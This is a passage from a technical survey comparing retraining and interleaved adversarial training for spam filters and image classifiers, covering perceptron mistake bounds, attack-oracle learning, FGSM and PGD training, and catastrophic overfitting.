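RAD stops when the oracle returns no new attacks. This rule makes sense under full retraining because, if an old attack still gets through after a refit, the best fit to the whole pool misses that attack, and refitting to the same pool would not help. But after only a few SGD steps, an old attack may get through because training is unfinished.

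The same two disguises can illustrate this. Training starts at $w = (0,0)$ with no regulariser. Whenever a disguise evades the filter, training adds it to the weights, which is a hinge-loss step of size 1.

| Update | Disguise added | New $w$ | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | $a$ | (1, 0) | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | $b$ | (−1, 1) | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | $a$ | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
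| 4 | $a$ | (1, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | $b$ | (−1, 2) | −1 | 4 |
| 6 | $a$ | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | $a$ | (1, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | $b$ | (−1, 3) | −1 | 5 |
| 9 | $a$ | (0, 3) | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | $a$ | (1, 3) | 1 | 1 |

After two updates the weights are $(-1,1)$ and disguise $a$ works again, because the update on $b$ has undone the update on $a$. Both disguises are now in the pool, so RAD's rule would stop here and return a filter that $a$ evades. If the defender keeps updating until nothing evades the filter, the weights reach $(1,3)$ after ten updates.

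The bound still holds at $(-1,1)$. The pool is closed, and the pool loss and the adversarial risk both equal 2, the hinge loss on $a$. But the bound is of little use when the pool loss is this far above the minimum of 0.

If Li and Vorobeychik's description is read literally, nothing prevents this outcome, because the defender never returns to an old attack. On the looser reading, SGD would go on to fix the problem if $k$ is large enough. A safer rule is to stop only when no attack, new or old, evades the filter. If the pool contains attacks that no filter of this kind can block without also blocking ordinary mail, the defender can instead stop when the pool is closed and further training no longer lowers the pool loss.

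Li and colleagues' argument that RAD terminates relies on the pool growing in every round until the finite set of possible attacks runs out. The safer rule also allows updates on old attacks, which do not enlarge the pool, so the argument no longer limits how many of these updates occur. In the example, the pool stops growing after the second update, and eight more updates follow. Proving that the updates end requires a different argument.

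### The perceptron mistake bound

That argument is more than sixty years old. The *perceptron* is a linear classifier that changes its weights only when it misclassifies an input, adding the input if it is positive and subtracting it if it is negative. In *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, Novikoff (1963) gave a short proof that the number of changes is finite. He remarked that the theorem was already one of the most often re-proved results in the field.

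*Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2013) gives a version of the guarantee with an explicit number. Let $z = yx$ be the signed input, where $y$ is −1 for benign inputs and 1 for malicious ones, so that every $z$ should score above 0. Let $R$ be the largest norm of any input. Suppose some weight vector $w^*$ of length 1 gives every signed input a score of at least $m$, where $m > 0$ is the margin. Training starts at $w = 0$ and adds $z$ to the weights whenever $w \cdot z \le 0$.

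Each update has two effects:

- It raises $w^* \cdot w$ by $w^* \cdot z$, which is at least $m$. After $M$ updates, $w^* \cdot w \ge Mm$.
- It changes $\lVert w\rVert^2$ by $2\,w\cdot z + \lVert z\rVert^2$. The first term is not positive, because $z$ was a mistake, so the change is at most $R^2$. After $M$ updates, $\lVert w\rVert \le R\sqrt{M}$.

Since $w^*$ has length 1, $w^* \cdot w$ cannot exceed $\lVert w\rVert$. Therefore

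$$Mm \le R\sqrt{M}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M \le \left(\frac{R}{m}\right)^2 .$$

For the two disguises, $R = \sqrt5$, the length of $b$. The largest possible margin is $m = 1/\sqrt{10}$, in the direction of $(1,3)$, so the bound is $5 \times 10 = 50$ updates, but the process takes only ten. The bound is loose only because of its estimate of $\lVert w\rVert$, which allows a length of 7.1 after ten updates when the true length is 3.2. The process ends exactly in the direction of largest margin by coincidence, since the proof guarantees only some separator.

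The proof does not depend on the order of the inputs, so the attacker may choose each one after seeing the current weights. It does not depend on the pool either, so the defender can discard an attack after updating on it, as long as the attack counts as a mistake again if it comes back.

Hinge-loss SGD also updates on inputs that it classifies correctly with a score below 1, which raises the bound only a little. With step size 1, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives a bound of at most $(2 + R^2)/m^2$ updates, which is 70 for the two disguises. The textbook also notes that a perceptron run repeatedly over a fixed dataset will eventually complete a full pass without a mistake, at which point it separates the data. RAD's rule does not include this test for when to stop.

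In practice the defender would start from a trained filter. Novikoff's theorem allows any starting weights $w_0$, and the same two estimates then give, for steps of size $\eta$,

$$M \le \left(\frac{R}{m}\right)^2 + \frac{4\lVert w_0\rVert}{\eta\, m}.$$

Small steps can therefore take a long time when the starting weights are large and badly placed. From $w_0 = (-10, 0)$, the two-disguise example takes 20 unit steps instead of ten, because the first ten only cancel the starting weights.

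### What the mistake bound needs

The proof assumes that a single linear classifier separates everything the attacker could send from all benign data. The defender must also check the benign data for mistakes, because updates on attacks alone can gradually make the filter block benign mail. For example, the final weights $(1,3)$ would give a benign message $c = (4,-1)$ a score of 1, so the filter would block it. The weights $(1,5)$ classify all three messages correctly, giving $a$, $b$ and $c$ scores of 1, 3 and −1. If the defender treats $c$ as a mistake and continues training, the filter reaches these weights after ten more updates, two of them on $c$. The bound rises from 50 to 442 because $c$ is longer than the other inputs and the margin is smaller.

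For attackers with a limited range, the margin condition can follow from the original data. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, consider data with margin $\gamma$ and an attacker who can move each point by a distance of at most $\alpha < \gamma$. They show that the original data and all attacks together remain separable, with margin at least $\gamma - \alpha$. Inserting this into the perceptron bound gives at most

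$$\left(\frac{R+\alpha}{\gamma-\alpha}\right)^2$$

updates, where $R$ is now the largest norm in the original data. With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, the bound is 25 without an attacker, 121 for $\alpha = 0.1$ and about 14,000 for $\alpha = 0.19$.

Charles and colleagues also prove that refitting to the whole pool can be much slower than this. Their worst case has just one positive and one negative point, at $\gamma v$ and $-\gamma v$ for a unit vector $v$ in $d$ dimensions. In each round, the defender picks some linear classifier that makes no errors on the pool, and the attacker adds new attacks. An unlucky choice of classifiers can keep the margin on the original data at or below $\epsilon \le \alpha$ for

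$$\tfrac12 \exp\!\left(\frac{c\,(d-1)\,\epsilon^2}{(\gamma+\epsilon)^2}\right)$$

rounds, where $c$ is a constant. On the same data with $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the perceptron bound allows at most nine updates in any number of dimensions, and the result withstands every move of length $\alpha$. The comparison is somewhat unfair to full retraining, because RAD's trainer minimises a regularised loss, which favours large margins, while the theorem lets the trainer choose the worst error-free classifier.

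When attacks and benign data are not separable, the perceptron can cycle forever. *The Strategic Perceptron* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three applicants who all want to be accepted and can each move by up to 0.5. Applicants $A = (-1,0)$ and $C = (-0.5,-1)$ are unqualified, and $B = (0,-1)$ is qualified. The classifier accepts scores of 0 or higher.

After a mistake on $A$, the weights are $(1,0)$. The classifier then accepts $B$, but $C$ moves to $B$'s position, $(0,-1)$, and is accepted too. The learner subtracts that point, which gives $(1,1)$. This leaves $B$ about 0.71 from the boundary, too far to reach it by moving, so the classifier wrongly rejects $B$. The learner adds $B$, which returns the weights to $(1,0)$. If $B$ and $C$ keep arriving in turn, the learner repeats these mistakes forever.

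In this example, the classifier with weights $(1, 0.5)$ is perfect because $B$ can just reach the boundary, while $A$ and $C$ cannot. This depends on $B$ moving too. Li and Vorobeychik assume that benign senders do not react to the filter, and under that assumption no classifier can accept $B$ and reject $C$ in disguise. If the attacker also gets a fixed reward for getting through, a filter that stops every attack must label everything within the attacker's budget as malicious. The perceptron's condition then requires little more than the existence of a perfect linear filter with a positive margin.

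Ahmadi and colleagues restore a finite mistake bound in the harder setting, where everyone moves, by raising the algorithm's acceptance threshold and replacing each observed point with a surrogate that partly undoes the move. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (2024) combines their separate algorithms for two cost measures into one that also covers others. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) relies on the features of rejected applicants being genuine. In its model, these applicants have not moved, since moving would have gained them nothing.

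For data that no linear classifier separates, Mohri and Rostamizadeh give a bound that adds the hinge losses of the best classifier:

$$M \le \left(\frac{R}{\rho} + \sqrt{\sum_{t \in I} \max\{0,\, 1 - w^*\!\cdot z_t/\rho\}}\right)^2 ,$$

where $\rho$ is any target margin and $I$ is the set of rounds with an update. This helps if a few odd messages appear once each. It does not help against a spammer who keeps sending the same inseparable message, because the sum has a term for every update and grows with $M$. If an attack is identical to a benign message, the perceptron can alternate between the two forever.

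### Learning from an attack oracle

The perceptron argument covers only linear filters, but repeatedly finding attacks and updating on them works for other classifiers too. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, analyse one such procedure, CycleRobust. The learner does not know which changes the attacker may make. It can only give a classifier and a labelled example to a perfect attack oracle, which either returns a permitted version of the example that the classifier gets wrong or certifies that there is none. CycleRobust goes through the training examples in turn, adds each successful attack to its pool and updates the classifier. It stops after a full pass without a successful attack.

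The number of updates depends on the *Littlestone dimension* of the class of classifiers, written $\mathrm{lit}$. This is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree, with an input at each node and the two possible labels on its branches, such that for every path, some classifier in the class agrees with the labels along it. An adversary who walks down the tree can force a mistake at each level. The Standard Optimal Algorithm makes at most $\mathrm{lit}$ mistakes if some classifier in the class labels every input correctly. For a class of $n$ thresholds on a line, the dimension is $\log_2 n$, as in a binary search.

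If some classifier in the class withstands every permitted attack, CycleRobust returns a classifier that makes no errors on the training examples or any permitted modification of them. To bring the error on attacked future examples below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, it needs on the order of $(\mathrm{lit} + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ training examples. Li and Vorobeychik's bound, by contrast, covers only the training set. Montasser and colleagues count $\mathrm{lit}$ oracle calls per training example for CycleRobust, although the final pass, which finds no errors, adds one more.

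For linear spam filters with binary features, the Littlestone dimension is surprisingly small. It never exceeds the base-2 logarithm of the number of classifiers, and there are at most $2^{d^2}$ different linear filters on $d \ge 2$ binary features. With 30 features, the dimension is therefore at most 900, even though the spammer has about a billion possible messages. But the Standard Optimal Algorithm takes a lot of computation, because it has to compare the Littlestone dimensions of huge sets of classifiers before each prediction. SGD makes no such comparisons. Montasser and colleagues concede that their methods are perhaps not easily implementable at this stage.

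They also study a defender who faces a real attacker after deployment, learns the true label of each submission and updates after every successful attack. The number of successful attacks is then at most the learner's mistake bound, however skilled the attacker is. A perceptron with margin $m$ therefore makes at most $(R/m)^2$ errors over its lifetime, counting both successful attacks and false alarms. This result may suit spam filtering better than one that relies on a perfect oracle. It still assumes that the class contains a perfectly robust classifier and that someone tells the defender which messages got through.

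For thresholds, Montasser and colleagues show that an attacker can force a number of successes proportional to $\mathrm{lit}$ against any learner, even one that knows the distribution of unattacked data exactly. The learner has to find out where the attacker's range ends, and only attacks reveal that. For classes in general, their lower bound is only of order $\log\log \mathrm{lit}$, which leaves a wide gap to the upper bound.

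With an imperfect oracle, the defender can return the first classifier that survives $\frac1\varepsilon \log(\mathrm{lit}/\delta)$ attacks in a row, each on a freshly drawn example. With a mistake bound of 50 in place of $\mathrm{lit}$, and with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, the classifier must survive about 138 attacks in a row, and the whole procedure takes at most about 7,000 attacks. The returned classifier then fails against the same attacker at most 5% of the time, with 95% confidence.

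Li and Vorobeychik's extended bound requires knowing how often the oracle misses the best attack. The survival test avoids this requirement by measuring the attacker's success directly, and the proof allows for an attacker that does better against some classifiers than others. However, the guarantee covers only the attacker used in training, and a stronger one may do much better.

All but one of these results assume that some classifier makes no errors under attack. The exception, which is for the perfect oracle, guarantees an error rate at most $\varepsilon$ more than twice the best achievable rate. If the best classifier fails on 10% of attacked examples, the learner may fail on slightly more than 20%.

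*Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) gives an exact mistake bound for a related game. In each round, the learner sees an altered input and predicts its label, and then the adversary reveals the label and the original input. The learner knows which alterations are possible, but the adversary also chooses the original data. If some classifier in the class is never wrong under attack, the lowest mistake bound that any learner can guarantee equals an adversarial version of the Littlestone dimension. This dimension is defined using a tree in which each node has two original inputs, one for each label, that the adversary can turn into the same altered input.

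This dimension is never larger than the ordinary one, because putting that shared input at each node turns the tree into an ordinary Littlestone tree. If no classifier is perfect, the learner makes about $\sqrt{LT}$ more mistakes in expectation over $T$ rounds than the best classifier, up to logarithmic factors, where $L$ is the adversarial dimension. Spam filtering rarely meets the conditions of the game, because spammers do not reveal what they would have written without a filter.

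### Robust optimisation with online updates

The guarantees so far concern the number of mistakes, and they do not limit the loss when some mistakes are unavoidable. Robust optimisation has results about constraint violations instead. *Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning* (Ben-Tal, Koren and colleagues, 2014) reverses the roles in one-at-a-time updating. The attacker's side takes the gradient steps, and the designer solves an ordinary, non-robust problem from scratch for the current scenario alone.

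In the notation of Mutapcic and Boyd's cutting-set problem, each round moves every scenario $u_i$ a small step in the direction that increases $f_i(v, u_i)$ for the latest design $v$. An ordinary solver then finds a design that violates no constraint by more than $\epsilon$ in the new scenarios. After $T$ rounds, the method returns $\bar v$, the average of the designs it found. If no such design exists in some round, the robust problem has no solution.

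The proof combines three facts. The solver keeps the average of $f_i(v^t, u_i^t)$ at or below $\epsilon$. By a standard result on online gradient steps, no fixed scenario would have done better against the sequence of designs than the moving one by more than $GD/\sqrt{T}$ on average, where $G$ bounds the gradients and $D$ is the diameter of the set of scenarios. Finally, because $f_i$ is convex in the design, the average design violates a constraint by no more than the designs do on average. So for every $u$ in the set,

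$$f_i(\bar v, u) \;\le\; \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_i(v^t, u) \;\le\; \epsilon + \frac{GD}{\sqrt T} \;\le\; 2\epsilon \qquad\text{once } T \ge \frac{G^2D^2}{\epsilon^2}.$$

With $GD = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the theorem's bound is 10,000 calls to the ordinary solver. This bound does not depend directly on the number of design variables, whereas the worst-case bound for cutting-set methods grows exponentially with it. Ben-Tal and colleagues' method also needs no pool of scenarios, because each solve uses only the latest ones.

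The method requires $f_i$ to be concave in the scenario and the set of scenarios to be convex, but a spammer's finite list of messages is not convex. A second version does not need a convex set, but it requires $f_i$ to be linear in the scenario and a procedure that approximately finds the worst scenario for any given linear function. A linear filter fits this version if the defender requires every permitted variant of each spam message to score at least 1, since $1 - w \cdot x'$ is linear in $x'$. With high probability, the result then violates no requirement by more than $4\epsilon$.

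*Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization* replaces the solver entirely with updates that need less computation. It also shows how a small change to Ben-Tal and colleagues' method lets the designer minimise an objective directly. Without this change, the designer has to guess a value for the objective, test whether a design can achieve it, and repeat this in a binary search.

These proofs do not apply to neural networks, whose losses are not convex in the weights. Two networks can each block an attack while the network with their average weights lets it through. Even for a linear filter, the guarantee covers only the average over all rounds, and the weights from the last round may do considerably worse.

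## How does generating attacks during training differ?

Interleaved adversarial training generates attacks during an ordinary training run, so the weights and the attacks change together. It is the standard approach for neural networks, which take a lot of computation to train even once. Between 2013 and 2017, researchers changed both how much unattacked data they trained on and how strong the attacks were.

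### Four procedures

In the earliest interleaved procedure, from 2013, the researchers who first reported adversarial examples in neural networks mixed a pool of attacks into the original training data and continually replaced a random part of the pool with newly generated attacks. On MNIST, a small network trained this way misclassified less than 1.2% of ordinary test images, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with only a penalty on large weights. Goodfellow and colleagues recall that the search for each attack was too slow for extensive experiments.

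Their own *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) needs only one gradient. It moves every pixel by the same amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, l(f_w(x), y)\big).$$

At each step, they computed this attack against the current weights and trained on the clean and attacked versions together, with the loss

$$\alpha\, l(f_w(x), y) + (1-\alpha)\, l(f_w(x'), y), \qquad \alpha = 0.5 .$$

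The value 0.5 was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they did not tune it. On MNIST, the error rate on FGSM attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with two kinds of random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%. Accuracy on ordinary images improved slightly.

In their experiments, attacks computed against the original network caused a 19.6% error rate on the hardened network, higher than the 17.9% from attacks computed against the hardened network itself. This looks odd in hindsight, because an attacker who knows the network's weights should do better than one who does not.

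Kurakin and colleagues took the method to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. From each batch of $m = 32$ images, they replaced $k = 16$ with attacked versions and minimised

$$\frac{1}{(m-k)+\kappa k}\left(\sum_{\text{clean}} l(f_w(x_i), y_i) + \kappa \sum_{\text{attacked}} l(f_w(x'_i), y_i)\right), \qquad \kappa = 0.3 .$$

Attacked images therefore made up half of the batch but carried only 23% of the weight. Each replacement lasted for a single step, since the original images stayed in the training set and could appear unaltered in later batches.

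Their main attack also took one step, but towards the label that the network considered least likely. They drew $\epsilon$ at random for each image, because networks trained with a single value withstood only attacks of that size. Against the largest attacks they tested, this training raised accuracy from 29.5% to 73.9%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 78.4% to 77.6%. But when the attack took many small steps towards the least likely label, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 1.5%, hardly better than the ordinary network's 0.7%.

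In these tests, keeping half of each batch clean preserved accuracy on clean images with almost no loss of robustness. Replacing all 32 images with attacked versions, instead of 16, lowered clean accuracy from 77.6% to 76.3% and raised accuracy under the largest attacks only from 75.4% to 75.8%.

Mądry and colleagues dropped the clean half and trained on attacked images alone. Their attack, *projected gradient descent* (PGD), repeats a small FGSM step and moves the result back into the permitted set $S(x)$ whenever it leaves:

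$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\big(x^t + a\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x\, l(f_w(x^t), y))\big).$$

Here $a$ is the size of each step and $\Pi$ is the move back. The attack started from a random point near the image and took 40 steps on MNIST and seven on CIFAR-10. The MNIST network correctly classified 98.8% of clean images and 89.3% of images under the strongest attack tested. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%.

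Kurakin and colleagues found no benefit from training on multi-step attacks, and suspected that such training needed much larger networks. Mądry and colleagues' results fit that suspicion. Their smallest networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, while larger ones learned to resist the attack. However, these experiments used much simpler datasets than ImageNet, so network size may not be the whole explanation.

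### Comparison with retraining

The table sets the four procedures beside full retraining and one-at-a-time updating.

| Method | Weights the attack targets | Attacks kept? | Originals kept? | When training stops | Loss that training lowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining (RAD) | Weights after each complete fit | All | Yes | The oracle finds no new attack | Sum over the whole pool |
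| One-at-a-time updating | Current weights | All, though perhaps only to recognise repeats | Yes, though perhaps unused after the first fit | "Convergence", which Li and Vorobeychik do not define | Loss on the newest attack, or on the pool |
| 2013 procedure | Recent weights | For a while | Yes | No stated rule | Loss on original data and current attacks |
| Goodfellow and colleagues | Current weights | No | Yes, with half the weight | Error on attacked validation images stops falling | Average of clean and attacked loss |
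| Kurakin and colleagues | Current weights | No | In the dataset, but half of each batch is attacked | After about 150,000 steps | Weighted average of clean and attacked loss |
| Mądry and colleagues | Current weights | No | Only as starting points for attacks | After a fixed number of passes | Robust loss, approximately |

RAD adds up the losses on all versions of a message, whereas Mądry and colleagues count only the worst version they can find. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) compared similar choices for a network that had to withstand three kinds of image change. One strategy added up the losses on all three attacks, and another trained only on the most damaging one. Either strategy could leave the network strong against one attack and weak against another.

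Their own method combines the three kinds of change in a single attack, choosing the most damaging one at every step. On CIFAR-10, it reached 47.0% accuracy against all three, compared with at most 40.6% for the simpler strategies. Formally, it minimises the same worst-case loss as the strategy of picking the most damaging finished attack, so its gain over that strategy must come from a better search for attacks.

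### How close is one-at-a-time updating to interleaving?

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, write interleaved training as a loop over single examples. The defender attacks one example using the current weights, takes a gradient step on the result, and moves on to the next. Under a literal reading, one-at-a-time updating takes the same step for a malicious message.

One-at-a-time updating skips attacks that fail or are already in the pool, and it repeats the gradient step until the new attack no longer works. Interleaved training takes one step on each attack, successful or not, and its batches normally include benign data too. With the hinge loss, skipping failed attacks makes little difference, because an attack that scores 1 or more doesn't change the weights.

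In the earlier example of the spammer with two disguises, interleaved training on that one message makes the same ten updates as in the earlier table if the defender uses a batch size of one and the same starting weights and step size. It ends at the same weights, $(1,3)$, where the hinge loss is zero and the weights stop moving.

A defender who kept a pool of past attacks and used RAD's stopping rule would do worse, because that rule stops training after two updates, when disguise $a$ still works. Interleaved training keeps no such pool, so it responds to $a$ whenever $a$ works again.

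This weakens the contrast that Li and Vorobeychik drew in 2018 between one-at-a-time updating and interleaving. Without a pool, one-at-a-time updating is nearly interleaving with a batch size of one. RAD and interleaved training both use SGD, but RAD also keeps a pool and stops training only after the oracle has checked the final weights.

They are right that their bound does not apply to interleaved training as published. None of the four procedures ends by checking that a pool is closed. But after any of them, a defender can freeze the weights and use the oracle to compute the adversarial risk of those weights directly, as with RAD. In the example with two disguises, the risk at $(1,3)$ is zero.

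The check can also return a bad result, and neither interleaved training nor RAD guarantees a good one in general. RAD's pool loss may still be high when it stops. But RAD continues to count old attacks during training, so its pool loss rises immediately if a change to the filter lets one through again. Interleaved training reacts only if the oracle finds that attack again.

### What happens when the attack is weak?

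Interleaved training calls the oracle far more often than RAD does. In the earlier example with 1,000 malicious messages, RAD called it 10,000 times over ten fits of 20 passes each. Interleaved training would call it 200,000 times over the same 200 passes if it attacked each malicious message once per pass. Wong and colleagues note that when each attack takes $N$ gradient steps, training typically takes about $N$ times as long as it would without attacks. A one-step attack such as FGSM is faster, but training with it can go wrong in several ways.

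When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network with FGSM, it correctly classified 87.0% of images under the largest attacks but only 76.6% of clean images. They call this *label leaking*. FGSM uses the true label to compute its changes, which are simple and predictable enough that the network can learn to infer the label from them. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label or when it took many steps.

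The MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues also showed label leaking, but on at most 79 of 10,000 test images. The attacks otherwise reduced accuracy by much more than that, which explains why nobody had noticed the leaking.

A spam filter could face a similar problem, because its oracle alters only malicious messages. If the alterations follow a predictable pattern, such as always adding the same harmless word, the filter may learn to recognise that pattern. A real spammer who adds other words would then get through. Keeping a pool would not prevent this, since the pooled attacks come from the same oracle.

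A second failure occurs when the attack cannot find damaging changes. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that a flexible network can reach a low loss on one-step attacks in two ways. It can resist every permitted change, or its loss can curve so sharply around each input that a single gradient points the attack in a useless direction.

Suppose an attacker can shift a malicious input by up to 1 in either direction, and a shift of $u$ gives it a score of $1 - 2u$. A one-step attack follows the slope at $u = 0$ to $u = 1$, where the score is −1 and the hinge loss is 2. Training could fix this by raising the score at $u = 1$, but it could also add a tiny bump at $u = 0$ that reverses the slope there. The attack would then go to $u = -1$, where the score is 3 and the loss is zero, even though an attacker who tried $u = 1$ would still succeed.

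Tramèr and colleagues found evidence of this in Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network. The one-step attack achieved on average 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack found on an ordinary network, but 7% on the hardened one. The hardened network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's, but they no longer pointed towards the most damaging changes.

One-step attacks computed against a different, undefended network exposed the weakness. They caused the hardened network to make errors on 36.3% of images, compared with 26.6% for one-step attacks computed against the hardened network itself. The odd MNIST result from 2014 has the same pattern on a smaller scale, and Tramèr and colleagues cite it as an early hint.

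Their remedy is to add attacks computed against other networks whose weights never change. Training cannot weaken those attacks, so it can lower the loss on them only by making the network classify them correctly. RAD's pool offers some of the same protection, because old attacks stay fixed while the weights change. But it does not protect RAD's final check, which still depends on how well the oracle searches.

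The remedy made ImageNet networks more robust to attacks generated on networks not used in training, but Mądry and colleagues note that PGD can still reliably defeat networks trained this way when the attacker knows their weights.

### The sudden collapse of one-step training

Partway through training, accuracy under PGD can suddenly drop to zero, even on the training data, while the network still appears to resist the one-step attack used in training. Wong and colleagues named this failure *catastrophic overfitting*. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with plain FGSM classified 85.2% of clean images correctly and none under PGD.

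Wong and colleagues found that one-step training worked if the attack started from a random point near the image instead of the image itself. This change raised accuracy under PGD to 44.0%, and a slightly longer step raised it to 46.1%. Training took 12 minutes, compared with 69 minutes for PGD training on the same hardware. They concluded that defenders do not need strong attacks during training, but their results do not fully support this, because PGD training with the same speed-ups reached 50.7%.

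The fix was also fragile, since a step of twice the permitted change brought the collapse back. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) shows that a random start also falls short when the attacker may make larger changes. With a limit of 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, twice the usual size, training with a random start gave 22.2% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.7% for PGD training. According to the paper, a random start helps because it makes the attack's total change smaller on average, and a single gradient predicts the loss better over short distances. In the experiments of *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start only delayed the collapse from the 20th pass over the data to the 70th.

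Many other fixes followed. *SORA* (2026) groups them by strategy, such as adding noise or adapting step sizes during training. The method from the 2022 paper stores changes from earlier in training and uses them as starting points for new attacks. This restores some memory of past attacks, but to improve the search, not as extra training data.

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty methods using the same network and training schedule. They measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best one-step method reached 50.1% in less than half the time of ordinary PGD training, which reached 44.3%. They conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. However, PGD training with *weight averaging*, which uses a running average of the weights instead of the latest ones, reached 50.5%, slightly more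 than the best one-step method.

Some one-step methods also remained unreliable. Over three runs, training with a random start averaged 43.1% with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, and one newer method averaged 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. These figures may make the methods look better than they are. The benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best under PGD on validation images, so a network that collapses late in training can still get a respectable score from a version saved before the collapse.

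### Is the collapse now understood?

Two papers from 2026 offer different explanations. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. On this view, the network relies on trigger-like patterns in the training attacks rather than on the informative features of the image. This resembles label leaking, where the network also uses information from the attack itself.

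In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) looks at the weights instead. Pan trained a network with plain FGSM and saved both its current weights and their running average every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, the network's accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while its accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights stayed robust throughout, at 44–46%.

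Pan then moved in small steps from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the training attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the whole path, but accuracy under PGD fell by 69–77%. Minimizing this loss therefore does almost nothing to move SGD back toward the robust weights. This is direct evidence that the loss on a weak attack can be low while adversarial risk is high, even when robust weights are nearby.

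The warning signs of the collapse lasted only 200 to 300 batches, too briefly to show up in measurements taken once per pass. During that time, the direction of the one-step attack gradually stopped matching that of PGD. Weak tests then overstated the network's robustness. Measured accuracy rose to 86% under a three-step attack, while a ten-step attack defeated the network.

Pan's remedy is to test the current weights with a ten-step attack after each pass and return to the averaged weights if accuracy drops too far. He combined it with a training loss that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. None of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed with the resets, compared with half of the runs without them. Accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45% over four runs, level with PGD training with weight averaging. Training on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, took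 roughly half as long as the multi-step method.

This makes the collapse avoidable in these tests, but the explanation is incomplete. Pan's account of why resets work assumes the weights drift without a persistent direction. He reports that this assumption fails for plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights eventually drift too and resets do not help. Yet his most detailed measurements of the collapse come from plain FGSM. His mathematical statements are informal, and the experiments cover small image datasets.

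The remedy also relies on a stronger attack than the one used for training. This ten-step attack serves much the same purpose as the oracle's final check in RAD, but it runs on held-out images after every pass, and its results can cause training to return to earlier weights.

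## What is lost when original data are replaced by synthetic attacks?

Li and Vorobeychik object most strongly to interleaved training when attacks replace the original data. They cite Kurakin and colleagues, who replaced the original data only for single steps. Mądry and colleagues are a better example because they trained on attacked images alone.

The guarantee for full retraining rests on three inequalities:

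$$L_N(w) \;\ge\; L_N(\hat w) \;\ge\; L_A(\hat w; O) \;\ge\; L_A^*(O).$$

The left inequality requires only exact training, and the right one always holds. A change to the data can therefore do damage only by breaking the middle inequality, which requires the training loss to cover everything in the adversarial risk, or by preventing retraining from ever stopping.

### A message with one disguise

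A one-dimensional example shows both kinds of damage. A spammer has an original message at $x = 1$ and a disguised version at $x = -1$. The filter's score is $wx$, the loss is $\max(0, 1 - wx)$, and the spammer sends whichever version scores lower. The example has no benign mail or regulariser. The two scores always have opposite signs, so no weight blocks both versions, and the defender can only minimise the loss.

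The lower score is $-|w|$, so the adversarial risk is $1 + |w|$. Its minimum is 1, at $w = 0$.

| $w$ | Loss on the original | Loss on the disguise | Loss on both (full pool) | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Full retraining starts from the original message and fits it with $w = 1$, the smallest weight that brings the loss to zero. The spammer then switches to the disguise, which goes into the pool. The pool loss is now 2 for every $w$ between −1 and 1, and higher outside that range. The pool is closed, and its lowest loss of 2 is above the lowest risk of 1, which satisfies the bound. The trainer may return any weight in the range, with a risk between 1 and 2. A slight penalty on large weights would make it return $w = 0$, which has the lowest risk.

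Suppose the defender replaces the original message with the disguise. Training reaches a loss of 0 at $w = -1$, but the spammer can go back to the original message, which gives the defender a loss of 2. The training loss is then below the lowest risk that any weight can achieve, so it is not an upper bound on the risk.

If the defender keeps retraining on only the latest attack, the next fit gives $w = 1$, the spammer returns to the disguise, and the weight alternates between 1 and −1 forever. Each filter handles the previous attack perfectly but has twice the lowest possible risk against the next one. A penalty of $\lambda w^2$ does not end the cycle. Once $\lambda$ exceeds ½, the penalty only makes the swings smaller, and the weight alternates between $1/(2\lambda)$ and $-1/(2\lambda)$.

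### Which data the bound needs

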